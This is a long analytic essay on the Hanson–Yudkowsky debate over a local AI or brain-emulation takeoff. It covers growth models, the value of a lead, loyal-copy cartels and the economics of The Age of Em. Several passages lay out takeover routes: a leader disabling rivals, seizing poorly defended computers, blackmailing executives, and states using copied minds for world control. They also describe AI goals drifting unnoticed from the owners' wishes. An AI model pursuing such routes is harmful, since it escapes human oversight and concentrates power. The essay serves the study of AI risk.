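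Hanson conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that data on the early eras are "pretty poor", and proposed to test the model against archaeology instead. If the shift to farming was about as smooth as the shift to industry, growth should have sped up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the burst of creativity that many scholars placed around 50,000 years ago. He cited new supporting finds, including a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with many of the objects typical of much later villages. These finds count against a sudden burst, but they would also fit a model with no separate eras.

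### One accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, had proposed such a model. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and so the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size. A general version is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is population or world product and s is a constant. This is the equation for reinvested intelligence again, with 1 + B in place of k, so any B above zero gives a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. Kremer's theory has B equal to 1.

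Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a version with random shocks to world product since 10,000 BC and estimated B at 0.55. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. If one doubling takes 19 years, the next takes 13 and the third 9, and all the doublings after the first take about 41 years in total. His full model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

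Roodman read the infinity as a sign that output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or might collapse, rather than as a literal forecast. He also took it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a similar curve, in which the human population became infinite on 13 November 2026.

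The two centuries since 1820 are the main evidence against a single hyperbolic curve. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year over that period, whereas on a hyperbolic curve the growth rate would have risen. Roodman also found that his model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. He accepted that growth may speed up in episodes.

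Hanson had tried a hyperbola and rejected it because its average error was 10% and it reached infinity in 2004. But his own models had eight adjustable parameters, compared with three for a simple hyperbola, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, Roodman pointed out that Hanson had never specified what kind of random error he expected, so the models couldn't be compared rigorously. One commenter argued that any particular set of three exponentials starts out less probable than a simpler curve, because more of its details have to be right. Garfinkel gave at least as much weight to the differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies.

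The choice between the two models makes limited difference to the forecast speed of growth. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky saw no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern, but concluded that both models point to a dramatic acceleration this century. Roodman thought Hanson's reasoning, if continued, also led to infinity. After a mode in which the economy doubles in weeks, the next revolution could come within days and bring doublings in seconds.

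The choice matters more for Hanson's claim about inequality. If history is one continuous acceleration, farming and industry are only periods when growth happened to be fast, and "the next transition" is no longer the same kind of event. The case for widely shared gains would then have to rest on how easily people copy one another, not on the shape of the growth curve.

Recent work on productivity challenges both models. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity goes from 100 to 102 and then to 104, for example, the second percentage increase is slightly smaller than the first. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reached the same result and found that professional forecasts fit it too. Philippon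 also found that the steps became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his history still has rare jumps of the kind Hanson looked for. World product also depends on population and capital, so it could still grow exponentially for a while. But if productivity grows this way, its doubling time lengthens throughout each era, and Hanson's method of dividing the present doubling time by 60 or 250 has no fixed number to start from.

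## Why Hanson expected any leader's advantage to stay small

Hanson opened the main exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool, in an essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves especially fast because each tool helps improve the next. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement and argued that such storms usually die down quickly.

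Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists reviewing a plan from a hypothetical company called UberTool. The company would spend millions on a promising set of tools that help improve each other, sell a few minor patents, and keep every important improvement to itself. Once its costs were low enough, it would enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince them that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

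Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start in such a useful technology. But the tools didn't make Engelbart's team radically productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed, having displaced almost nothing.

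Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see a modern computer. To be effective, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky instead attributed the failure to the limits of Engelbart's tools, which helped people type and rearrange their ideas but not have better ones. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is mechanical, an expected improvement of 20% was really 2%, too little to feed back into much further progress. His team also made only a small part of the technology it used. If a firm creates 1% of the progress it relies on, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% still comes from outside at the same rate, and competitors get it too.

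Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail if its tools were ordinary software. He thought an AI could succeed because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world now does. Much of the later argument was about whether any project could become that self-sufficient.

### What widens or narrows a lead

In "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed fifteen things that affect how far the best will be ahead of the rest. For example, the gap tends to be wider if the firms start with unequal resources, if winning one round helps a firm win the next, if the first to arrive can easily seize and defend something valuable, or if the firms work for longer before anyone compares the results.

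The gap also depends on how lumpy the design is, meaning how much its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose two teams compete for 100 points and each gets any given choice right half the time. If a single choice decides all the points, the teams end up 100 points apart half the time, but if there are a hundred choices worth one point each, they usually finish within about ten points of each other.

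Leaks narrow the gap because they let competitors copy whoever is doing best. They are more useful when competitors share standards, since a rival's part is then more likely to fit a firm's own machine. The law can prevent this kind of sharing, though it can also stop one firm from getting too far ahead.

Trade also narrows the gap. A firm that buys its inputs from other firms passes some of its gains on to them. Firms that own large shares in one another have less to fear from losing, and firms that find different niches may all survive. When there are more competitors, the leader is closer to the runner-up but further above the average.

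Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and suggested more. Competitors with very different designs will vary more in quality and may find it harder to share standards. Competitors with similar values are more likely to share information, especially if coming second is still worth something. Many projects can use the same good design, but an AI that takes over the world's badly defended computers can keep other AIs off them.

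Yudkowsky thought his most important suggestion was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought it helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to the list, but he wasn't sure he understood this one and didn't see why AIs would gain more from past successes than human tool-building teams do. The list doesn't weight its factors, so the two men could agree on nearly all of it and still expect opposite results.

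### Self-sufficiency, trade and war

Hanson thought that futurists habitually overestimate how self-sufficient future technology will be. In "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay he excerpted during the debate, he gave the example of space colonies that produce everything they need. Such colonies would be easier to build under the sea or in Antarctica, but hardly anyone wants to build them there. He thought a local takeoff required the same kind of independence: progress in one area of technology would have to depend only on advances in that area, and a small group would have to be able to keep making those advances at will. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

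Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer has its own processors and doesn't send hard problems to distant specialised machines, even though information is very easy to send. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing were probably well adapted to present conditions, and nobody knew which way future conditions would push them.

Yudkowsky argued that races become less stable as each competitor brings more of its supply chain and research in-house, even if they all start level. His main example was molecular nanotechnology. When a laboratory announces a battery that is 50% better, not much happens, because somebody still has to find an affordable way to manufacture it. But if a country could rebuild its weapons from raw atoms within minutes, the same announcement might set off a military crisis.

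Hanson worried that people would stop sharing because they expected others to stop. In "Total Tech Wars" he wrote that people can see any new technology as a winner-take-all war. If a substantial group believes this, it will refuse to trade and put all its resources into winning, and others may then have to do the same. He thought most conflicts in modern societies were much milder, because law and property stop winners from doing much harm to losers.

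In the comments, Yudkowsky distinguished three possible "landscapes" of technology. If the landscape is smooth, nobody comes to dominate, even if nobody shares their advances. If it is steep, a participant that hoards its advances can pull away from the others, but sharing prevents this. If it has cliffs, somebody will eventually make a discovery that would let them take over the world, however much everyone has shared. The expectation of war can produce a winner who takes everything only in a steep landscape. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs. Hanson said he would need a very good argument to believe that AI was so unlike every earlier technology, and that he had not yet heard one.

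A few days later Hanson suggested that rival projects could buy shares in one another. He took the idea from the board game *Imperial*, in which the players are bankers who lend money to the great powers of the First World War. A player who controls a threatened country can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting it. For AI projects, this would work only as long as the winner still obeyed the courts, and Yudkowsky's point about cliffs was that the winner might not have to.

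### Shared standards

In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson answered Yudkowsky's claim that AIs with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. Hanson agreed that the AI designs of 2008 were incompatible, but thought this was normal for a young technology. New technologies start in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few standards. Firms then compete by making small changes to a common design, and those that keep unusual standards tend to fall behind.

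He also thought AI would need a great deal of content, by which he meant the many small, separable pieces of knowledge and skill in a system. He distinguished content from architecture, the few design choices that affect the whole system. His emphasis on content was partly why he admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into computers by hand. If AI advances mainly by adding content, and developers share standards, a newcomer who starts from nothing will rarely beat a community that has been pooling content for years. The whole AI industry might then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead.

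If architecture matters more, one team could get far ahead by finding a series of deep insights. Hanson imagined twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping the team find the next. Those twenty doublings would make the system about a million times as effective, but he thought a takeover required sixty-odd doublings.

### How lumpy innovation is

The argument so far depends on how much difference a single innovation can make. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that citations to academic papers are about equally uneven in every field, and that the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. He also recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps in performance accounted for little of the overall improvement. The locomotive record is better evidence because it measures performance directly,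 whereas citations measure how much attention a paper gets. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't show.

Even if narrow technologies sometimes jump, Hanson expected the jumps to average out across a wider range of technologies. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he argued that a breakthrough in mental tasks as a whole would have to be even bigger than one in all of energy or transport. This argument assumes intelligence is a collection of many separate abilities. In their 2011 debate, Hanson compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city, which is spread over thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a single machine with a function, which one team could build better than anyone else.

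Many small innovations can also add up to a sudden jump, as in Hanson's own explanation of why humans outcompeted chimpanzees. He thought modest changes, such as language and free hands, had let humans pass on what they learned, and that culture brought only minor benefits until it had enough support, then an overwhelming advantage. So evidence that most innovations are small doesn't show that the gap between competitors must be small too.

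Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, often from different firms. One service might translate and another might test software. Learning how to do a task would be a separate service from doing it, so no single system would have to improve itself. Hanson discussed this proposal in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post from February 2019. It is related to his own argument that innovations come in small lumps, but Drexler was arguing that the work itself can be divided into small lumps.

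One critic, Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quoted, pointed out that deep learning systems trained to do a whole job had tended to beat those that engineers had divided into parts. He expected a single general agent to outperform a set of services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

Hanson compared the idea that one AI firm would come to do everything to the old prediction by Marx and Engels that capitalism would end with a few giant firms. According to economists, a firm usually does better to make something itself than to buy it if the work needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson wrote that most scholars therefore don't expect unregulated firms to become enormous. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI firm would do everything for long. It is a weaker reason to doubt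 that a firm could gain a temporary lead, which might be enough if the leader could use it to disable its rivals.

### What a foom would need

By 2023 Hanson was describing the feared version of foom as a combination of conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. One small project finds an extremely powerful innovation.
2. It keeps everyone else from using that innovation while its own system grows.
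3. The system becomes far more capable than its rivals in nearly every important area.
4. It can coordinate its own activities at its enormous new size.
5. It acts on its own plans and goals and is not merely a tool.
6. Its behaviour, which had passed its owners' tests, becomes almost unrelated to what they want, and nobody notices in time to stop it.

A project needs only the first four to outgrow the rest of the world. Without the last two, its owners would still control the system.

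The six conditions aren't independent. For example, a system that is far ahead in nearly every area would probably also be good at coordinating itself. A long list of conditions can therefore make a scenario look less likely than it is. If each of the six had an even chance and they were independent, all six would hold about 1.6% of the time.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduced a passage in which Hanson gave fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion. Hanson argued, for example, that architecture has made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research, that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. When a reader complained that the works Hanson cited didn't support him as strongly as his wording implied, Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson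 also wrote in the passage that a team would have to keep its innovation secret "for long enough", but none of his fifteen reasons addresses how long that would be.

### The value of a six-month lead

The length of time matters because a lead of a few months is worth more when growth is faster. Suppose that each project's capability doubles every D months, and that rivals match each of the leader's advances L months later. After t months the leader's capability has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). Its rivals are where the leader was L months earlier, at 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives

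lead = 2^(L/D)

The table shows how large an advantage a six-month lag gives the leader at different growth speeds. The last column gives the leader's share of the total if there are ten projects and the other nine are tied.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage over each rival | Leader's share among ten projects |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02-fold | 10% |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 14% |
| 3 months | 4-fold | 31% |
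| 1 month | 64-fold | 88% |

In every row, the rivals copy everything and never fall further behind in time. With a one-month doubling time, a lag of just over three months makes the leader stronger than all nine rivals combined. Each halving of the doubling time squares the leader's advantage, unless the lag shrinks too. If growth later slowed to one doubling a year, the 64-fold advantage would fall back to 1.4-fold, but only if the leader had not interfered with its rivals in the meantime.

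This is a serious problem for Hanson because he himself forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. In "Stuck In Throat" he wrote that the key issues came from Yudkowsky's timescale being so much shorter than "team lead times and reaction times". He was referring to an AI that doubled its abilities every hour, but the growth he forecast would also be too fast for many rivals to react to if they still needed six months to copy an advance.

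Hanson could answer that the lag would shrink as growth sped up, a possibility he raised in *Outside View of Singularity*. If the lag is always a tenth of the doubling time, the leader stays 7% ahead however fast growth is. This is plausible if fast-thinking machines also do the copying. Yudkowsky imagined emulations running at ten thousand times human speed, which would turn a fifty-minute lead into almost a year of working time. But rival emulations running at the same speed would have just as much working time to catch up. Studying a competitor's product would speed up too, but court cases, construction and human employees' moves between firms might not, and Hanson gave no evidence that they would.

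His other possible answer is that a leader invents only a small part of what it uses, as Engelbart's team did. Suppose a fraction f of the leader's growth comes from advances it keeps to itself for L months, and everyone gets the rest immediately. Its advantage is then 2^(fL/D). With a six-month lag and a one-month doubling time, the leader is 4% ahead if f is 1%, about 50% ahead if f is 10%, and eightfold ahead if f is half. This seems to be the better defence of Hanson's view because it doesn't require rivals to copy quickly, though it assumes that AI projects will still depend on one another's research after they have machines that can do research themselves.

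## How the emulation scenario begins, and whether copied minds would form a cartel

Hanson developed his view in most detail for brain emulation, the kind of machine intelligence he felt he understood best. In "Emulations Go Foom", an essay of 22 November 2008 that he and Yudkowsky later reprinted, he described how brain emulations, or "ems", might arrive and argued that the first project to build one would not take over the world. The scenario is a hard test of his position because an emulated engineer can do research, and a project that can copy its own engineers depends less on engineers elsewhere.

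### From the first scan to a new growth rate

Making an em takes scanners that can record a brain in enough detail, models of how brain cells behave, and computers large enough to run the result. Hanson's scenario begins with investors estimating their chances of success. An em that costs more to run than any human wage, after allowing for its speed, would have little direct use. But the exclusive right to make ems that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

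Society might gain from a trillion-dollar project even if it had only a 1% chance of success. Hanson didn't expect anyone to fund it, because investors would capture only a small part of the gain, and because so many clever-looking people were already making crazy claims that a sound proposal wouldn't stand out. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars.

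Most of them would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, though probably very expensive to run. The team would then try one shortcut after another in the simulation, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and the rest slowly, mostly from many small improvements.

Sales would begin once an em cost much less than the wages of some profession whose members the project could scan. Regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and employers would need time to reorganise. Ems and their owners would then come to dominate the economy. The fastest ems would work on priorities such as better computer chips, and firms could quickly make as many workers as they needed, so the whole economy would speed up. Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, faster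 rate once the easy improvements ran out, as had happened after earlier transitions.

The economist James Miller expected the first em to appear while ems were still very expensive. In "Billion Dollar Bots", a guest essay published the same day, he pointed out that a project can make up for poor software with more hardware, which it can rent. A group with $300 million could rent roughly $3 billion worth of off-peak computers for a thousand hours, long enough to prove that its em worked. The em might think at a tenth of human speed. Firms and rich individuals would accept the loss for a place in history.

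Everyone would then expect cheap ems years before they arrived, and Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions on the race. The long warning helps Hanson's case, since rivals would have time to catch up. It also makes a government more likely to run the leading project.

### Why the leader might earn trillions and not rule

Hanson couldn't imagine many different approaches to emulation, so he thought rivals could copy a successful one without starting again. He also expected many leaks, and found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Different teams might be first to make a faithful em, to sell one, and to cut costs much further. Success would depend on thousands of small innovations and production details, and on good relations with suppliers, distributors and regulators.

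The winner might still make many trillions of dollars, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Hanson thought self-interest would discourage the winners from capricious destruction, as it always had.

But a one-year lead is harmless only if it shrinks before the fast growth begins, because a year's lead is a much larger advantage once capabilities double every month.

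A week later, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson conceded that much depends on which technology arrives last. If scanning and cell models are ready early, ems will replace workers gradually as computers get cheaper. But if computers are already cheap when one group makes the last breakthrough in cell modelling, its ems will cost far less than human workers from the first day. He agreed that such a group could become enormously rich and use the wealth as it liked.

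### The feedback from emulated researchers

Carl Shulman, later a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, replied to "Emulations Go Foom" the day it appeared. His guest essay "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" starts from the moment when ems become cheap enough to sell. At that point the project can run another copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would pay an outsider. The copy can study an unfamiliar field at high speed, and the project can then duplicate it many times. Hardware then limits progress, rather than the supply of experts.

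Shulman wrote s for the researcher-years spent so far on improving ems, h for the project's hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e

Here e depends on s, because past research makes ems cheaper to run. If 2,000 people had been making good progress and the project now had enough hardware for two million equally able copies, the copies would do a year's worth of the original team's research in about nine hours. Shulman argued that a large hardware base would therefore turn steady improvement into an explosion.

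His equation supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Extra hardware speeds up the whole sequence of improvements but doesn't stop returns from diminishing. If each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much total research as the one before, the leader would get through the first several doublings very quickly, but each would still take longer than the last. The equation also treats two million researchers as a thousand times as productive as 2,000, although many would duplicate one another's work.

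A government could supply the hardware by handing over its country's server farms. A private project could pay for hardware by having fast ems write music, games and books, then selling these works online without revealing who wrote them. Shulman also imagined the project secretly approaching a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, whom it might persuade, bribe or blackmail.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and could be rented out for $100. If the leader uses the em in its own laboratory, it gives up $100 an hour in rent, the same amount a rival would pay for that work. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its ems "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if firms gained so much by buying wholesale from themselves, they would merge into large cooperatives, but that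 real conglomerates are usually more efficient when broken up.

Hanson is right if a shortage of hardware fixes the number of ems, because each em used for research is one fewer to rent out. But if the leader can always run another copy, an extra researcher costs it only $10, while a rival without the design still pays $100. Shulman added that selling the technology would give away the secret, so even a firm that cared only about profit might keep the technology to itself for a while and improve it. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. That would pay for research, but the rival would still have to discover or steal the design.

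### A cartel of loyal copies

Shulman's more distinctive argument was about loyalty. Hanson expected leaks to keep projects close together, and many leaks happen because an employee wants something the employer doesn't. Shulman gave the example of the Manhattan Project, which had more trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union than from the Nazis because many of its scientists supported communism.

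An em project could avoid this problem by scanning a few experts who share an ideology. Millions of copies, all starting out with the same aims, would replace the thousands of employees it had once needed. They could buy much of the world's hardware in several countries, bargain with governments as a single bloc, and keep their improvements to themselves. Shulman thought no earlier cartel had been both so large and so cohesive.

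A state could go further by scanning people chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty, and testing the copies exhaustively, to destruction if necessary. Some copies would do research while others controlled military robots and watched the population. Nuclear weapons would deter a foreign attack in the meantime, as they do now. The state would regularly replace the copies with fresh ones from a saved file to keep their values from drifting, and earlier versions would check how each new lesson or modification affected the copies' motives. With ems running a thousand or a million times faster than people, Shulman thought the state could soon extend its control to the whole planet.

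He thought a government of social democrats or libertarians, not just a tyrannical one, might do the same if it expected the alternative to be a worse government or unrestrained competition among ems. He very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology to a private firm.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) added an economic motive to the argument. He used "superorganism" for a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its owner or leaders could save an em's state when it was most alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might raise productivity severalfold, so that superorganisms would outcompete ems that cared about their own survival.

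Some people might accept such a life. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledged that the survey didn't cover copies that exist side by side, which is the case that matters here.

Shulman's second guest essay, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", posed a dilemma for Hanson's scenario, in which most ems earn barely enough to rent the hardware they run on. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all specialists in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, ems trained in the new one outbid the Alices for hardware, and the Alices face deletion. If the Alices can resist, the owners of the hardware may lose their property. If the owners can make whole groups of ems submit to deletion, a state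 could use the same methods to build its cartel.

### Whether the copies would stay loyal

Hanson replied that profit-seeking projects would scan people chosen for their earning power and sanity as ems, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and added that learning to change human nature substantially would take time. He granted that one could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin would run an em project, and suggested that everyone agree to prevent it.

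The comparison with twins is weak for new copies. Twins share genes and lead separate lives, but two copies of an em share every memory up to the moment of copying. They might grow apart over months of different work, but Shulman's state would replace them before that happened. Hanson's point about profit is stronger, though it doesn't apply to a government that puts loyalty first.

In "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", Hanson denied that his scenario needed unusually obedient ems. Ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive elderly, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. Owners could fit hardware with devices that track it and disable it when the lease runs out. They could introduce new versions slowly so that fewer ems faced eviction at once, or arrange for other copies of the same person to own the hardware and switch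 it off. He argued that all of this would take far less control than a world dictatorship would need.

Shulman asked what chance Hanson gave a secret government project with a six-month lead. Hanson didn't give a number and asked for Shulman's model of how a totalitarian world regime would arise. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

Hanson answered the 2010 paper more fully in his post *Shulman On Superorgs*. He argued that resetting copies throws away what they have learned. If a thousand copies adapt to a thousand different jobs, there may be no way to merge their skills into one mind, and a single all-round version may be worse at each job than the specialist. He also argued that contracts and property rights can secure most of the gains from cooperation more cheaply. For example, an em could agree before copying that a copy's life will end when it can't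 earn enough to support itself. He added that, in nature and in human organisations, shared values hold small groups together better than large ones. He accepted that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but saw no reason to expect this across a whole civilisation.

Yudkowsky doubted Hanson's assumption that ems would remain ordinary human minds. He argued that anyone who could make an em a thousand times cheaper without driving it insane would understand it well enough to upgrade it. Hanson replied that the savings were relative to a first em that would probably simulate far more detail than necessary. A team can remove the excess without understanding the brain, as long as it can check that the em behaves as before.

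But a team could also look for upgrades by trial and error. Shulman suggested simulating drugs or surgery on many copies and keeping whatever worked, though most changes would leave the em impaired or mentally ill. Ems might also write a better AI from scratch. A million copies working at a thousand times human speed would do more than 80 million researcher-years of work in a month. Hanson had left other kinds of machine intelligence out of his scenario. He expected better minds to be very hard to design, but allowed that such a rich society might manage it.

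### Copies that are not human

Shulman soon applied the argument to other software. In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he considered any program that could replace human workers in almost every job and that its owners could copy cheaply.

Hanson's replies about twins and human nature are much weaker when applied to AIs that aren't copied from human minds. Human copies might quarrel because each wants to go on living, but an AI could be built without that wish. Its makers also wouldn't have to find a loyal person to scan, since they could try to design or train the motives they wanted. If they failed, though, every copy would start with the same fault, and the cartel might pursue aims that nobody had chosen.

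The drawback of resetting applies to any AI that learns on the job, unless its makers can combine what different copies have learned, which may be easier with an AI than with a brain. Hanson's argument about contracts also applies to AI, but only while courts can enforce contracts against the AI's owners. Copies with identical aims can still coordinate badly if they don't know what the others are doing.

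Competition limits any cartel, including one made up of copied minds. Loyal copies help a leading project protect its secrets, but a rival a few months behind can staff itself with loyal copies too. Several cohesive blocs might then compete. Shulman thought such blocs could enforce treaties by placing joint inspection teams in one another's territory and regularly restoring the inspectors to a saved state, so that they couldn't use what they had seen to plan an attack. Enough of these treaties could produce a singleton even if no project had outgrown the rest.

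## The society of emulated workers in The Age of Em

Hanson expected copied minds to compete for work and doubted that they would form a ruling cartel. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes how that competition would affect wages, cities, politics and family life. Most ems in the book earn little more than it costs to run them, while ordinary humans live on their investments.

### One assumption and many standard results

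Hanson makes one large assumption, that firms can make ems cheaply, and then applies standard results from physics, computer science and the social sciences to see what follows. For each detail he chooses either the most likely value or a simple one that makes analysis easier. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumes that ems are hard to redesign. Firms can copy them, stop them and change their speed, but can otherwise make only a few small changes, or "tweaks".

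In an interview with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compared this kind of simplifying to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, which he said theorists usually do. He assumes that ems will keep human habits that nobody can fully explain, such as swearing.

Hanson puts the odds that the whole picture is accurate at less than one in a thousand. Each detail could still be likely, because 66 independent details that are each 90% likely would all be right only about once in a thousand times. He also says that he rarely combines several details to draw further conclusions, so readers can reject one and keep most of the rest. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), quotes Hanson's less demanding estimate that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall.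 If the analysis is useless without the assumptions, these figures imply that he gave them roughly a one-in-three chance.

The idea goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an article in the magazine *Extropy*. At the time, Hanson called ems "uploads". He compared making one to moving an old program onto a new computer, and thought this might be easier than designing a mind from scratch.

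### How copying lowers wages

In Hanson's main example from 1994, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. The upload might agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it had to repay a loan for its hardware.

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and that one of them is uploaded. Each copy of her needs $10,000 a year for its hardware, energy and loan. The first copy earns far more than that, and so does the hundredth, so investors keep funding copies until the wage falls to near $10,000. Even if most uploads refused to be copied on such terms, wages would still fall as long as a few accepted and couldn't conspire to limit their numbers. Many of the original lawyers then lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of the same woman.

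The process also selects for values. Uploads who will work for little pay, and who value life even when it is hard or short, leave the most copies. Hanson expected evolution to become a powerful influence on human values again, because uploads can reproduce as fast as factories can build hardware.

Hanson predicts that by the time firms have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Ems are poor by that measure, but they don't go hungry or fall ill, and they spend their leisure in luxurious virtual worlds. They may work twelve hours of each day they experience.

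Peter McCluskey (2016), in his review *The Age of Em*, asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%. An em earning 50% above subsistence can spend a third of its income on things other than survival, while one earning 1% above has almost nothing to spare. McCluskey thought that Hanson hinted at the higher figure, and that one could just as well describe such ems as rich people with high living expenses.

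### When machines raise human wages and when they replace workers

Machines have mostly raised wages so far, so Hanson needed to explain why ems would lower them. He had announced a formal model in September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and developed it in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, the economy consists of many jobs, and doing one job better makes the others more valuable. A computer that takes over the accounts replaces the accountant, but it also makes the work of the people who still design, sell and manage more valuable. While computers do only a few jobs, this gain outweighs the effect of replacement, and wages rise. Once computers can do nearly all jobs, replacement can outweigh the gain, because no employer will pay a person more than an equally good machine costs.

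In the simplest version, steady growth is

growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson set a at 1% a year, h at 1.5%, and p at about 35%, which halves prices every two years. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, output grows by (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year.

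If machines can do all human work, factories can make labour, and its weight moves from α to γ. Then α is 0, γ is 0.27, and growth is (1 + 9.36) / 0.23, or 45%. The slowly growing human population no longer matters, and falling computer prices make more than a quarter of the inputs cheaper, up from a fiftieth. The last column of the table shows the case where customers still insist on humans for some services, so human labour keeps a weight of 0.05.

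| | Machines only assist people | Machines can do every job | Some jobs stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Economy doubles in | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |
| Human wages | double in about 25 years | halve every 2 years | double in about 28 months |

In the middle column, wages fall as fast as computer prices, and the number of machine workers more than doubles every year. Human workers do much better in the last column, though their wages start from a fifth of labour's former share of output. The outcome depends on whether the owners of capital will pay extra for a human waiter or nurse.

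The change could be abrupt. In a version of the model with a range of jobs, Hanson supposed that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a fairly hard job as in a fairly easy one. If output per person then grew by 22% a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years.

These settings, which Hanson called conservative, give a doubling time of 18 months, whereas the book uses one month. He based the one-month figure partly on his study of past growth eras and partly on how long factories take to make their own weight in similar machines. For example, a 3D printer could print half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks.

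Bryan Caplan, an economist at Hanson's university, called the monthly figure Hanson's "single craziest claim". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Caplan, 2016), he wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to scarce materials, would slow growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answered that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan replied that a monthly doubling has to overcome bottlenecks that come faster and faster, and put its chance at no more than one in a million even if ems exist. Hanson's wage model gives good reason to think Caplan is too pessimistic about growth in general, since it produces a tenfold increase without very bold settings. But it assumes that firms can build any kind of capital instantly, which Caplan doubted, and it doesn't reach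 a doubling time of one month.

### Speeds, clans and copies made for one task

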